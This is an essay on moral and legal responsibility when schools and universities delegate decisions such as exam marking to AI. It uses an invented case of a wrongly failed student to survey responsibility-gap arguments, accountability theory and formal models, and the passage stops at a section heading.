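# Who answers for decisions handed to AI in education and other institutions

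## What is delegated, and what it means to answer for a decision

Schools, universities, exam boards and public bodies increasingly hand part of their decision-making to AI systems, which propose marks, sort applicants and identify pupils who may drop out. Delegation here means letting an AI system do some or all of the work of reaching a decision that a person or institution has the job of making. When such a decision is wrong, the person it harms may struggle to find out who must explain it, who should correct it, who deserves blame and who has to pay. Philosophers, lawyers and educators give conflicting answers, partly because the word "responsibility" covers several different things.

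In an invented case, a student writes an exam answer that deserves 62 out of 100, and any experienced examiner who read it carefully would give it about that mark. A marking model gives it 38. The lecturer has 120 scripts to get through, sees the 38 on his screen above a paragraph of plausible comments, and signs it off. His department bought the tool, and an outside company (the vendor) built it. The pass mark is 40, so the student fails and loses her place on the course. Nobody acted out of malice, and each person did roughly what a busy person in their position does.

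### What education hands over

Marking is only one of the tasks delegated to AI. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff, 2025) sorts the uses by whom they serve. Learners get automatic feedback on written answers, concept maps and hand-drawn scientific models. They also get tutoring systems that keep a running estimate of what each learner knows and use it to choose the next exercise. Each choice is a small placement decision, repeated throughout the course. Teachers get lesson materials, reworded physics problems, scores for exam scripts, and dashboards that show where a class is stuck. Institutions get software that screens applications for admission and early-warning systems that search student records for signs that someone will fail or leave. Other products estimate whether a machine wrote an essay, watch candidates by webcam during a remote exam (proctoring),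 or rate teachers from their pupils' results.

The stakes of delegated decisions vary widely. A badly chosen exercise wastes ten minutes of a learner's time, while a wrong mark or a wrong rejection can redirect a career. The EU's AI Act classes most educational uses as high-risk because they "may determine the educational and professional course of a person's life". Kieser and colleagues want a finer classification because they think the paperwork could stop harmless uses along with dangerous ones.

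Apart from the stakes, there is the matter of how much of the decision a person keeps. Four degrees are worth separating:

- Advice. The lecturer marks the script himself, and the system points out things he may want to look at, such as a paragraph that resembles a common misconception.
- A first draft with sign-off. The system proposes a mark, and a person approves or changes it before it counts.
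- A decision that stands unless someone challenges it. The mark takes effect by itself, and a person looks at it only if the student objects.
- Full automation. The mark takes effect and nobody has the job of reconsidering it.

What changes along this scale is who has to notice a mistake. Under advice or sign-off, that is the lecturer's job. Once the mark stands unless challenged, the job falls to the student, who usually knows least about how the mark came about. Under full automation it is nobody's. (A tutoring system's choice of the next exercise is often fully automatic, and hardly anyone minds, because so little hangs on each choice.)

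The 62/38 case is formally a first draft with sign-off, but it may not have worked that way in practice. Marking 120 scripts at twenty minutes each takes forty hours, while approving 120 marks at one minute each takes two. At that pace a lecturer can catch a missing page or an absurd score, but he can't re-mark the scripts. People also tend to go along with a machine's suggestion, which psychologists call automation bias. If he would have approved any plausible mark, then the 38 was in effect a decision that stood unless the student challenged it, even though he had signed it off.

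### Five senses of "responsible"

Vincent (2010), in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, distinguishes six concepts called responsibility and uses the distinctions to diagnose common disputes about it. Five senses of responsibility matter most in the student's case, and they apply to different people.

Causal responsibility means being among the causes of an outcome. The lecturer, the department, the vendor and the model all have it for the 38. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explains that moral responsibility does not follow from causal responsibility, since a young child can cause an outcome without being the kind of agent who can properly be held responsible. Being that kind of agent requires certain capacities. According to the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2011), philosophers have often taken these to include rational thought, choice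 and voluntary decision. Few people think a marking model has these capacities, so at first look it is only a cause of the failed exam.

Role responsibility means the duties that come with a position. The lecturer's role includes marking fairly, and the department's includes choosing tools with care. Kieser and colleagues divide the duties between developers and educators. Developers must train on data that represent the students in question, and should build systems that report how uncertain each output is. Educators must use a tool only for the tasks and groups its developers trained it for, and should keep the final decision where the stakes are high. So the lecturer, the department and the vendor all bear some role responsibility for the 38, though for different parts of what went wrong.

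Being answerable for a decision means being open to a legitimate demand to explain and justify it to those it affects. The lecturer is the first person answerable for the mark, because he approved it, but he is badly placed to explain it because he has not read the script. If asked why the answer got 38, he can repeat the comments on the screen, or he can read the script and may find that he disagrees with them.

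Blameworthiness means deserving blame for a wrong, and it normally requires some fault. At first look, the lecturer seems to deserve some blame for not reading. The department may also deserve some if it gave him 120 scripts and two days, as may the vendor if it knew that the model handled unusual answers badly and did not say so. The story does not include enough detail to determine how much blame each deserves.

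Liability is a legal duty to compensate or face a penalty, and it can exist without fault. The university is the natural first candidate, since the student deals with it and not with the software company. People often confuse liability with responsibility in general, a habit that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* criticises. The distinction matters here because the university could pay the student a decent sum and still leave her without an explanation of the 38.

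### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually name two conditions for blaming someone for an action (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, 2018). The control condition is that the person acted with an adequate degree of control or freedom, and the knowledge condition is that they were sufficiently aware of what the action involved. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces a similar pair back to Aristotle: the capacity to understand the considerations that bear on an action, and the capacity to direct one's own behaviour.

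The encyclopedia entry distinguishes four things a person may need to be aware of: the action itself, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives to it. The lecturer knows that a fail can cost a student her place, and that he could open the script. But he is not aware of his action under the description that matters, because he thinks he is confirming a fail when he is failing a student who passed.

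That ignorance excuses him only if he isn't to blame for it. The philosopher Holly Smith uses the term "benighting act" for an act or omission that leaves a person without the knowledge that what they go on to do is wrong. In the encyclopedia's example, a man throws away his gym's operating booklet unread, later mistakes a wall button for a light switch, and starts a treadmill with a woman standing on it. Signing off an unread script looks like the same kind of failure. If so, the lecturer's blame for the 38 derives from his blame for not reading the script.

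Some philosophers, including Michael Zimmerman, think this move proves less than it seems to. On their view, the lecturer is to blame for not reading the script only if he was aware at the time that skipping it was wrong. If he wasn't, he is to blame only if an earlier culpable act explains why he wasn't, and that act must meet the same condition, and so on back. There may be no such act to find. Their opponents reply that dormant knowledge is enough, since otherwise anyone could avoid blame by taking care not to think about what they were doing. This reply fits the lecturer rather well. If he would say, when asked, that marking software makes mistakes, he still knows it when it is late and he has sixty scripts left.

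Even a conscientious lecturer may also not know how far to trust the tool's output for a particular student. Kieser and colleagues work through a hypothetical early-warning system tested on 1,000 students, of whom 50 fail their final exam. The system classifies 930 students correctly, an accuracy of 93 per cent. Yet it catches only 30 of the 50 who fail, and of the 80 students it flags, 50 go on to pass. These last figures are more informative than the accuracy rate, but they are still averages, and a teacher deciding about one student needs to know how reliable that one prediction is. Likewise, a vendor's assurance that its model usually agrees with human markers gives the lecturer a reason to trust the tool in general but almost no information about this script. If the screen had shown that the 38 was an uncertain estimate, he would have been better placed to get the mark right and would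 have had less excuse for getting it wrong.

As for control, he had the power to change the mark but not the time to check them all. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, observes that officials who say "I had no choice" usually mean that they did not choose the range of options. He argues that they are still responsible, but that critics must say which alternatives were realistically open. Reading all 120 scripts may not have been realistic, but reading those within a few marks of the pass line surely was, and they would have included a 38.

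### Many hands

So far the lecturer has had most of the attention, mainly because he is the easiest person to see, but many others are involved. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that when many officials contribute in many ways to a decision, it becomes hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. He called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about government and did not have computers in mind.

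Helen Nissenbaum extended the point to software in 1996, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, extends it to machine learning. Somebody chose the essays the marking model learned from, and somebody else decided what would count as good performance. The vendor may well have adapted a general-purpose model that another company trained. If the 38 arose because that model's general design didn't suit exam marking, its maker can say that it never promised that its model could mark exams, and the vendor can say that it relied on a reputable component. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless regard tracing such harms as a technical problem that people can solve.

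They also describe an excuse that suits statistical systems especially well. Suppose developers promise that a skin-cancer detector will be 94 per cent accurate, and it is. The developers can then attribute every missed cancer to expected error, and the marking vendor can do the same with the 38. That explains to the student why some scripts get wrong marks, but not why nobody arranged to catch the error in hers.

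Thompson responds that individuals are responsible more often than it seems when many people contribute to a decision. He rejects the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". The lecturer might say that any colleague with 120 scripts would have signed too, but each colleague could use the same excuse, and then nobody would be responsible for something that somebody did. Thompson also concedes that the harm done by a large organisation can exceed the sum of everyone's fair share of the blame. He therefore proposes appointing people in advance to oversee the process and fix its design. In the student's department, that could mean a named person who re-marks a sample of scripts each term.

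### Accountability as a relation

Blame depends on what a person did and knew, whereas accountability, in the sense most common in the study of government, is an arrangement between two parties. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens calls them the actor and the forum. The actor must explain and justify what it did, the forum can question the actor and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. All of these elements are required. If the university publishes a web page about how its marking tool works, that is transparency, which helps, but it doesn't make anyone answer questions. If a committee hears the lecturer out but can do nothing afterwards, Bovens would not count that either, though the consequences need not be formal punishment. An ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints, often cannot impose a penalty but can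 still get results.

The student might find several forums: an appeals panel, a court, an outside complaints body, or the lecturer's professional peers. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes, because each forum applies its own standards. A court will ask whether the university acted lawfully, and peers will ask whether the lecturer marked as a competent marker would. He could satisfy one and not the other.

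When many people have contributed to a decision, the forum has to decide whom to summon, and Bovens lists four options. It can treat the organisation as a single actor, so that the university answers. It can call the person at the top, here perhaps the head of department, who answers for everyone below. It can pick any member and hold that person to account for the whole, though Bovens thinks this is rarely fair outside small collegiate bodies. Or it can judge each individual by his or her own contribution. He considers this last option the most morally adequate, but the first spares the forum a long inquiry into who did what.

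Someone can therefore be the right person to answer for a decision without being at fault. Cooper and colleagues point out that an actor may be accountable because of their position, or simply because they can give an explanation. The marking model can't be the accountable actor. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, argues that in too many cases nobody can question today's AI, discuss its actions with it or sanction it, and proposes that the forum question a party responsible for the system instead.

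### Five positions

People fall into roughly five camps on which party that should be, and whether there always is one. Some hold that delegation can leave no one responsible because, as the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004, the people who run a learning machine may be unable to control or predict what it does. Others deny that this ever happens, since some person always chose to build the system, buy it or trust it. Defenders of professional judgement object to the delegation itself, because they see marking as part of a lecturer's job and think he cannot hand it over and still be doing that job. A fourth camp wants the institution to answer, because the lecturer had little say in the arrangement and risks becoming what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, which the science site AIhub explains as a person who absorbs blame as the front of a car absorbs impact. The fifth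 grants that responsibility may become weaker, but thinks this is acceptable if the machine marks better than tired people do. Besides principles, the camps disagree about whether a lecturer who checks a machine's mark is still making the decision, whom people actually blame, whether people behave worse with a machine in between, and whether the law can settle who answers before anything has gone wrong.

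## The view that delegation can leave no one responsible

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from how people normally assign responsibility for machines. An operating manual describes what a machine will do. Someone who uses the machine as instructed accepts responsibility for the results, but if it does something the manual doesn't cover, responsibility goes back to the manufacturer. For example, someone who burns their house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode in normal use.

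He thought machine learning would break this arrangement, since nobody can write the manual for a machine whose behaviour comes from experience. If we spell out the step about the machine itself, the argument runs:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which for Matthias includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. A learning system acts on what it has picked up from examples or from its surroundings, and not only on what its programmers wrote.
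3. So neither its makers nor its users can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. Someone who can't predict what a system will do in a particular case doesn't control what it does there.
5. So neither makers nor users are responsible for what it does there.
6. The system can't be responsible either.
7. So sometimes no one is responsible.

One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually approach the minimum, but it could not have predicted this wait. A system that learns by trial and error has to make errors to learn, so its designer can't remove them all.

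A marking model that a vendor trains once and then freezes is a milder case, because the vendor can test it before release. Still, nobody can look inside it for the rule that turned a 62 into a 38. Matthias pointed out that people can only infer what a neural network has learned by giving it test inputs and observing the outputs. He also anticipated the reply that a person should check each output. If every machine could have a human expert beside it, he wrote, nobody would need the machine. He was thinking of remote clinics without a pathologist, but he also counted economic obstacles to supervision. The lecturer faces these, because the department bought the tool to save the forty hours that proper checking would take.

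His conclusion was that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face the gap.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argued along the same lines about autonomous weapons. He considers whether the designers, the officer who ordered the weapon's use or the machine itself could be blamed if it did something we would call a war crime if a soldier did it. The more independently the weapon acts, the less fair it is to blame the designers or the officer, and nobody can punish a machine. If we insisted on blaming the officer, he says in a passage that Danaher (2017) quotes in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, we would sometimes hold a person entirely responsible for acts they did not control. In Schieman's summary, Sparrow infers that no such weapon can meet the rules of just war, which require that someone be properly responsible for unjustified killing.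 He would therefore have armies do without these weapons, the option that Matthias thought unrealistic.

John Danaher added the point of view of the people harmed. *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI* (Khomkhunsorn, 2025) quotes a 2016 article in which he argued that people generally want to find someone who deserves punishment, and that a "retribution gap" results when no one does. This makes the problem worse for the lecturer, because the desire to punish persists even without a proper target. The student and her parents will want someone disciplined, and his name is on the mark. One danger of a responsibility gap, then, is that people will blame whoever is nearest.

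### Four gaps in the student's case

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that there are at least four such gaps, that Matthias identified only one of them, and that machine learning is only one of the causes.

The one he found is the culpability gap. AI can make outcomes so hard to predict and control that the people who contributed to a wrong all have legitimate excuses. The 38 is not a clear example, because the lecturer could have read the scripts near the pass mark and didn't. But suppose the model had given the student 31. The lecturer read every script between 35 and 45, which is about as much as anyone could ask of him. The vendor had tested the model on similar exams and published its error rates, and the department had set a manageable workload. The student still fails, and it is hard to name anyone who deserves blame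 for it. (Large organisations produced cases like this long before machine learning, through the problem of many hands, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out.)

A moral accountability gap exists when people can't explain to one another why they did what they did. Opaque models, long chains of decision-makers and companies that keep their methods secret all contribute to it. The lecturer, for example, can't tell the student why she got 38. This gap doesn't depend on a mistake. If the model had given her 62, he still couldn't have explained the grade.

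Public accountability is Bovens's relation between actor and forum, applied to bodies with a public function. Delegating marking to an AI tool makes this harder by moving some of the lecturer's discretion to the vendor. The lecturer used to decide how much credit to give a correct answer reached by an unusual method, and an exam board could ask him about it. With the tool, the credit depends partly on which scripts the vendor trained the model on, and the vendor may decline to discuss that. An appeals panel could question the lecturer at length without reaching the person who chose the scripts.

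The remaining gap is in active responsibility, the forward-looking duty to prevent harm. Some people don't realise they have this duty, and others do but lack the training or motivation to act on it. A product manager at the vendor may sincerely believe that she helps lecturers by saving them time, and that students who are wrongly failed are the university's business. The lecturer may know that he ought to check, but nobody has shown him what the model tends to get wrong, and his head of department praises whoever finishes first. This gap can exist from the day the department buys the tool, before any student has sat the exam.

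Training, disclosure and better contracts could do much to narrow three of these gaps. Culpability is different, because if nobody met the conditions for blame at the time, no later reform will make anyone culpable. Khomkhunsorn accepts that accountability and active responsibility have gaps but denies that culpability does, so the dispute about Matthias's argument is mostly about the 31.

### When does a procedure leave a gap?

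Logicians have tried to define responsibility gaps precisely enough to prove things about them. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, study procedures in which each agent acts once, in a fixed order, knowing what the earlier agents did. They start from the principle that a person is responsible only if they could have done otherwise. They cite the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who formulated the principle in order to attack it. They interpret the principle strictly, so that an agent is responsible for a bad outcome if, given what earlier agents had done, the agent could have guaranteed an acceptable outcome whatever the later agents did.

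In symbols, let γ be a formula that is true when the outcome is acceptable, and let s₁, …, sₙ be what the n agents actually did. Agent i is responsible when

¬γ(s₁, …, sₙ) and ∃t ∀xᵢ₊₁ … ∀xₙ γ(s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁, t, xᵢ₊₁, …, xₙ).

Here t is an action open to agent i, and the x's range over everything the later agents might do. A procedure has a gap if it can end badly with no agent responsible, and "diffusion" if it can end badly with more than one responsible.

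In a hypothetical marking chain, an AI model proposes a mark of 38 for a script, the lecturer confirms or corrects it, and a moderator then samples scripts. If anyone who read this script would give it 62, who is responsible for the 38 depends on the department's rule for changing marks.

| Rule for changing a mark | Who could have guaranteed a 62 after the model proposed 38 |
|---|---|
| Either person may correct it, and the moderator may read any script | Lecturer and moderator |
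| Either person may correct it, but the moderator reads a random sample, which misses this script | Lecturer only |
| Both must agree to any change, and the lecturer confirms the 38 | Nobody |

The rule that both must agree produces a gap, and a department might adopt it for good reasons, such as stopping lecturers from favouring particular students. Jiang and Naumov discuss a case with the same structure, clemency for prisoners on death row. In many US states, a prisoner gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board refuses, the governor can't overrule it. But the board couldn't have guaranteed clemency by agreeing, because the governor might then have refused.

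I left the model out of the table. Read literally, the definition makes it responsible under all three rules, since it could have proposed 62. Jiang and Naumov suggest that for now the responsibility of artificial agents should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. Matthias would answer that the vendor couldn't have guaranteed a 62 either.

This view depends heavily on the word "guarantee". By the strict definition, the lecturer is not responsible under the both-must-agree rule, but few people would excuse him, since he did nothing to get the mark changed. The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees ask instead whether someone failed to take the action most effective in preventing the outcome, and by that test he is responsible. The strict definition also leaves out what people know. If the moderator's sample misses the 31, the definition makes the lecturer responsible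 for it, however sensible his checking was, because he could have read that script too.

A person can also be responsible for the gap itself. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives the example of a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the chair assigned a reviewer, the reviewer is responsible. If the chair assigned nobody, the chair is responsible for the fact that no one is, which Jiang and Naumov call second-order responsibility. The lecturer who confirms the 38 under the both-must-agree rule also has second-order responsibility, because if he had objected and the moderator had refused, the moderator would have been responsible. Jiang and Naumov prove that in a procedure with n agents who each act once in order, someone is always responsible at some level up to the nth. This limits the gap view, but it shows only that somebody could have arranged things so that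 a responsible person existed, not that whoever could have done so deserves blame for the mark.

Responsibility gaps can also arise without machines. Three examiners might each want to fail a thesis on one criterion only, the first on argument, the second on evidence and the third on originality. If they vote criterion by criterion, the thesis passes all three by two votes to one, and it is unclear who is responsible for the pass. Jiang and Naumov report a theorem that Braham and van Hees proved about committees whose members judge the options independently on fixed criteria. If a procedure for such a committee has no gaps and no fragmentation, which is their term for different people being responsible for different aspects of the outcome, then it is a dictatorship, in which one person determines the result.

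This result covers only this kind of committee, so it isn't a general argument for letting the lecturer mark alone. Jiang and Naumov stress that many procedures in which people act in turn avoid both gaps and diffusion without a dictator. For procedures with several rounds, Naumov and Tao found a milder condition. When everyone can see what the others have done, a procedure is free of gaps exactly when every path through it includes a point at which one person could settle the outcome either way. For marking, that would mean ensuring that at some stage one person can change the mark on their own authority.

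### The Accountability Horizon

The most ambitious formal claim so far is an impossibility theorem. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, consider groups of people and AI systems that influence one another, and ask how to divide responsibility for an outcome into shares. They set four conditions, or axioms:

- Attributability: only agents who causally affected the outcome get a share.
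- Foreseeability bound: no agent's share exceeds the probability with which that agent could foresee the outcome.
- Non-vacuity: at least one share is larger than some minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to one.

The theorem concerns feedback loops that contain both people and AI systems. Each AI system has an autonomy score between 0 and 1, which is higher the more it acts outside what its supervisor would approve and the less the supervisor can infer about its beliefs. Let Λ be the lowest score in a loop with k members. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, so by attributability only they can have shares. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that none of them can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. By the foreseeability bound, the shares then add up to at most k(1 − Λ). Completeness requires a total of one, which is impossible once Λ exceeds 1 − 1/k. With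 three members the threshold is two-thirds. At Λ = 0.7 the shares add up to at most 0.9, and a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. (Non-vacuity plays no part in the contradiction.)

None of this applies to the student's 38, because her mark moves one way, from model to lecturer to moderator, and Tibebu and Shemtaga exempt one-way chains however autonomous the model is. A loop could form if the model adjusted to the lecturer's corrections while he was still marking the batch. Even then the autonomy would have to be high, since their hypothetical hospital, in which doctors and AI systems do form a loop, scores 0.175 against a threshold of 0.667. They also ran the formulas on 3,000 randomly generated groups, but they acknowledge that this tests the theory's internal consistency and not whether real institutions resemble it.

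An ordinary university would reject the foreseeability bound. If a department uses no AI and gives about one script in fifty a seriously wrong mark, the lecturer and the moderator could each foresee an error in any given script with a probability of roughly 2 per cent. The bound caps their shares at about 0.02 each, which leaves about 0.96 of the responsibility with no one. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this result for groups below the threshold only by assuming that the contributors' foresight adds up to at least one. The bound also lets a lecturer reduce their responsibility by choosing to know less. And it fits badly with joint and several liability, which they cite in support of completeness. Under that legal rule, a court can make one defendant pay for the whole of a shared harm, however small a part of it that defendant could foresee.

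If the shares are shares of blame, the bound is a little more plausible, but completeness then looks wrong, because some harms are accidents and there may be no blame to divide. The theorem needs a single notion of responsibility that satisfies both axioms, and I doubt there is one. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves note that the impossibility disappears if a group can be responsible as a group, and a university that answers to the student as one body is taking responsibility in that way.

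### Control over the choice to delegate

Matthias's argument is most vulnerable where it moves from "nobody could predict this result" to "nobody controlled it". Suppose a department marks 4,000 scripts a year with a tool that gets 2 per cent of them badly wrong. The department can't predict which students will be affected, but it can expect about eighty such errors a year and decide whether to use the tool.

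Matthias anticipated this objection and answered it in footnotes. He allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warnings, but called that a different point. He also wrote that even if 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their optimum, this is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't help decide who is responsible. But we don't normally require a guarantee before we hold people responsible. We hold a drunk driver responsible even though he can't predict whom he will hit, or whether he will hit anyone. Khomkhunsorn, borrowing a distinction from Himmelreich and Köhler, says that Matthias assumes responsibility requires strong control, which is full and direct, when weak control, which is partial or indirect, is enough. The department has weak control over all eighty wrong marks.

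A defender of the gap can reply that responsibility for running a risk differs from responsibility for what happened to this student. If the department took every reasonable precaution, it did nothing wrong, yet she still received a failing grade on an exam she had passed. Khomkhunsorn would call this blameless harm. His example is an attentive driver, within the speed limit, who hits a pedestrian running into the road. Nobody is to blame, and there is no gap because nothing here calls for blame.

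I don't think the comparison quite works. The driver did not adopt a policy that he knew would put eighty pedestrians a year in front of his car. The department did something like that, so it owes those students a justification. If the justification is good, perhaps because human markers would have made more mistakes, the department isn't to blame, but it still has to explain itself. If the justification is bad, the department is to blame, even though the individual marks were unpredictable.

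The gap argument is stronger where even the error rate is unforeseeable, for instance if an update changes the model halfway through the exam season and nobody had reason to expect it. It is also stronger where there is no real alternative to the machine. Matthias's examples include planetary exploration, traffic control and diagnosis in places without a pathologist, and he could plausibly say that people in those situations have little choice. Universities marked exams before they had marking models and could do so again, though with drawbacks. The department therefore had a choice about using the model, even if the lecturer did not.

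Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. A head of department could sign one for the marking tool. Sparrow's objection about the officer would still apply if signing made her blameworthy for marks she couldn't control. Maximilian Kiener's alternative is attractive partly because it avoids this problem by letting people make themselves answerable for such harms without taking on the blame.

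In *From coder to creator*, Matthias (2009) moved towards a solution by proposing five criteria for a purely legal responsibility of machines, which would avoid the question of whether machines have minds. He later told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap meant tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

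## The view that people always remain responsible

Some philosophers think there is no responsibility gap, because some person is still responsible when an AI system does harm. They disagree about who that person is and what being responsible involves. The hardest case for all of them is the one in which a student who deserved 62 was given 31 and failed, even though everyone took reasonable care.

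Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, separates people who doubt that responsibility gaps exist from people who accept that they do but see little reason to worry. Peter Königs, writing in 2022, seems to belong to the second group.

### What is the problem supposed to be?

Königs argues that anyone who worries about the gap must explain how a machine's autonomy could cancel people's responsibility, and why it would matter if it did. He sees no reason why the machine's autonomy should excuse a manufacturer, programmer or operator who was negligent, reckless or malicious, so a gap could arise only where everyone took proper care. This weakens the most natural worry about gaps, that people will stop trying to prevent harm if nobody is responsible for it. A vendor that skipped its tests would be to blame for the 31, so vendors still have a reason to run tests.

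Marc Champagne quotes these arguments to dispute them. In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), Champagne argues that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, just as a calamity is, so nobody can admit that one exists and deny that it is a problem. But Königs could accept that definition and say that there is no gap, because there is nobody to blame for the 31 and nothing that calls for blame. That would put him in Friedman's first group without changing his beliefs about the case.

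Champagne's better objection is that nobody can take care over a truly autonomous machine, because telling engineers to try harder is no use if they can't foresee or limit what it will do. He compares such a machine to the revolver in *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cowboys that choose their own direction. But he also writes that only autonomy resembling free will produces responsibility gaps, and that nobody has yet built a robot that makes its own decisions. By that standard, neither the marking tool nor Matthias's lift produces a gap, although Champagne uses the lift as an example.

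### The person who gave the order

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, writing about autonomous weapons in 2019, argues that commanders can be responsible because they are in command. He rejects the assumption that a commander has no control over whether such a weapon does wrongful harm. Roughly, he holds that someone controls an outcome if it would follow from their order, in this situation and similar ones, and would not happen without the order. A commander can meet that test without choosing the target. Even Sparrow granted something close to this, writing that if a weapon were merely unreliable, using it would be like firing long-range artillery, and the officer who decided to fire would remain responsible.

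In the student's case, the head of department is the closest equivalent to a commander. But Himmelreich's claim covers only commanders who can avoid any risk of harm by not deploying the weapon. No university can avoid that risk in marking, because tired examiners also fail students who should pass. Still, if a careful examiner would otherwise have marked her script, the student would have passed without the tool, so the decision to buy it changed her result.

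Others spread responsibility more widely. A paper on autonomous weapons from the Dutch think tank HCSS (2025) argues that politicians and commanders who knew, or should have known, that a weapon's effects would be unpredictable are responsible if they used it and unjust harm resulted. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share the responsibility. Matthias treated unpredictability as an excuse, but here it counts against the people who knew about it. Wood (2024) adds that, despite the hype about "autonomous" weapons, one or more people are almost always plainly responsible for deciding to deploy them.

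These arguments show who is responsible for using the tool. They are less helpful if using it was a reasonable decision, as it may have been in the case of the 31. The student would then learn that the head of department is responsible for a sensible purchase, which doesn't answer her question.

Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) that existing practices of responsibility can adapt to new machines. He separates three "faces" of responsibility: attributing an action to someone, holding someone accountable for it, and asking someone to answer for it. If these are separate, one can fail while the others still work. Perhaps nobody deserves the student's resentment, but she can still ask for reasons, and the university can still change how it uses the tool.

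### Why the machine can't take the responsibility

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, reaches a similar conclusion by examining the machine. Sarma treats an agent as something that norms can govern, which requires two capacities. The agent must treat some limits as absolute, so that no gain elsewhere can outweigh them, and it must stop when it is about to cross one. Sarma argues that language models trained on people's rankings of their outputs have neither capacity. The training combines accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into a single score, and the model learns to score highly. Even a very large penalty for crossing a limit doesn't make the limit absolute, because a large enough gain elsewhere can still outweigh the penalty.

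One of Sarma's examples is an aircraft whose instruments contradict one another. The autopilot keeps calculating from the bad readings, while a human pilot realises something is wrong and stops relying on them. Similarly, an examiner who finds a page missing from a script will look for it, while a marking model may simply mark what it has. The vendor could add a check for missing pages, but Sarma would call that a rule, and norms also apply to cases that no one thought to write a rule for. So the model is an instrument, and only the people around it can be held accountable.

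The technical argument is open to dispute. Developers optimise a model while they train it, but a finished model just computes outputs, and they can put a mechanism around it that stops it whatever its score. Even if Sarma is right that the machine can't be responsible, that doesn't close the gap, because it doesn't show that any of the people meet the conditions for responsibility. Matthias agreed that the machine can't be responsible, and used this as a step in his argument that sometimes nobody is. Sarma also warns that professionals who have to verify a machine's outputs under pressure may end up ticking off criteria. The only people who could answer for the decisions would then no longer really be judging them.

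### Kiener on answering without fault

The most developed case against the gap is by Maximilian Kiener. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that AI produces too many responsible people rather than too few. By responsibility he means answerability, which takes more than an eyewitness's report of what happened, since an answerable person has to justify their own part in it. He proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if:

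1. they caused it, or contributed to causing it, and
2. they already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

Meeting both conditions is enough to make someone answerable, though there may be other ways. He calls this answerability "strict" because neither condition requires fault. Someone may have done everything their obligation required and still have to answer for the harm if it happens anyway.

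Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who is alert, sober and obeying the rules of the road runs over a child. Williams used the case to describe agent-regret, the particular sorrow of someone whose own action led to a tragedy, even without fault. Kiener uses it to ask what the driver owes the parents. The driver caused the death, and everyone who drives has an obligation to guard against hitting people, so he meets both conditions. The parents may ask him to explain what happened from his side and to acknowledge his part in it. He can answer briefly that he did his best, that it wasn't enough, and that the rest was beyond his control. They are entitled to hear this from him even if they already know that he drove carefully.

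Khomkhunsorn's attentive driver is almost identical to this one, and Khomkhunsorn concluded that nothing in the case warrants blame. Kiener agrees, but thinks the driver still owes the parents something.

Most philosophers who write about answerability would reject this. David Shoemaker, for example, thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the accident reflects no judgement of the driver's. Kiener disagrees, building on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason "does not evaporate" when someone fails to act on it, even if the failure was justified. Suppose a parent has good reason to take the children to the beach but can't go today. That reason becomes one to go tomorrow, make it up to them in some other way, or at least apologise. Gardner called this doing the next best thing. Kiener argues that the driver's next best thing can't be to dismiss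 the death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him, because that would be disrespectful and would harm the parents again. The driver avoids this by answering them.

But Gardner was writing about reasons that people fail to act on, and this driver did everything anyone could have asked of him. Kiener knows he is extending the idea. He points to the difference between what the driver's precautions were meant to achieve and what happened, and he claims only that strict answerability best explains what the driver owes. A critic might say that the driver just owes the parents compassion, and that this is enough to explain why a shrug would appal us. But a bystander owes them compassion too, and nobody would expect the bystander to account for himself, so the driver's special position still needs an explanation like the one Kiener offers.

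Strict answerability is easy to confuse with strict liability. Under strict liability, a court can make someone pay, or punish them, however careful they were. Under strict answerability, a careful person must still answer, but evidence of their care may be their whole answer, and it protects them from blame. For example, strict liability would require the university to compensate the student whatever precautions it took, whereas strict answerability would require the head of department to explain to her why the department used the tool and how it checked the marks.

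### Who has to answer for the 31

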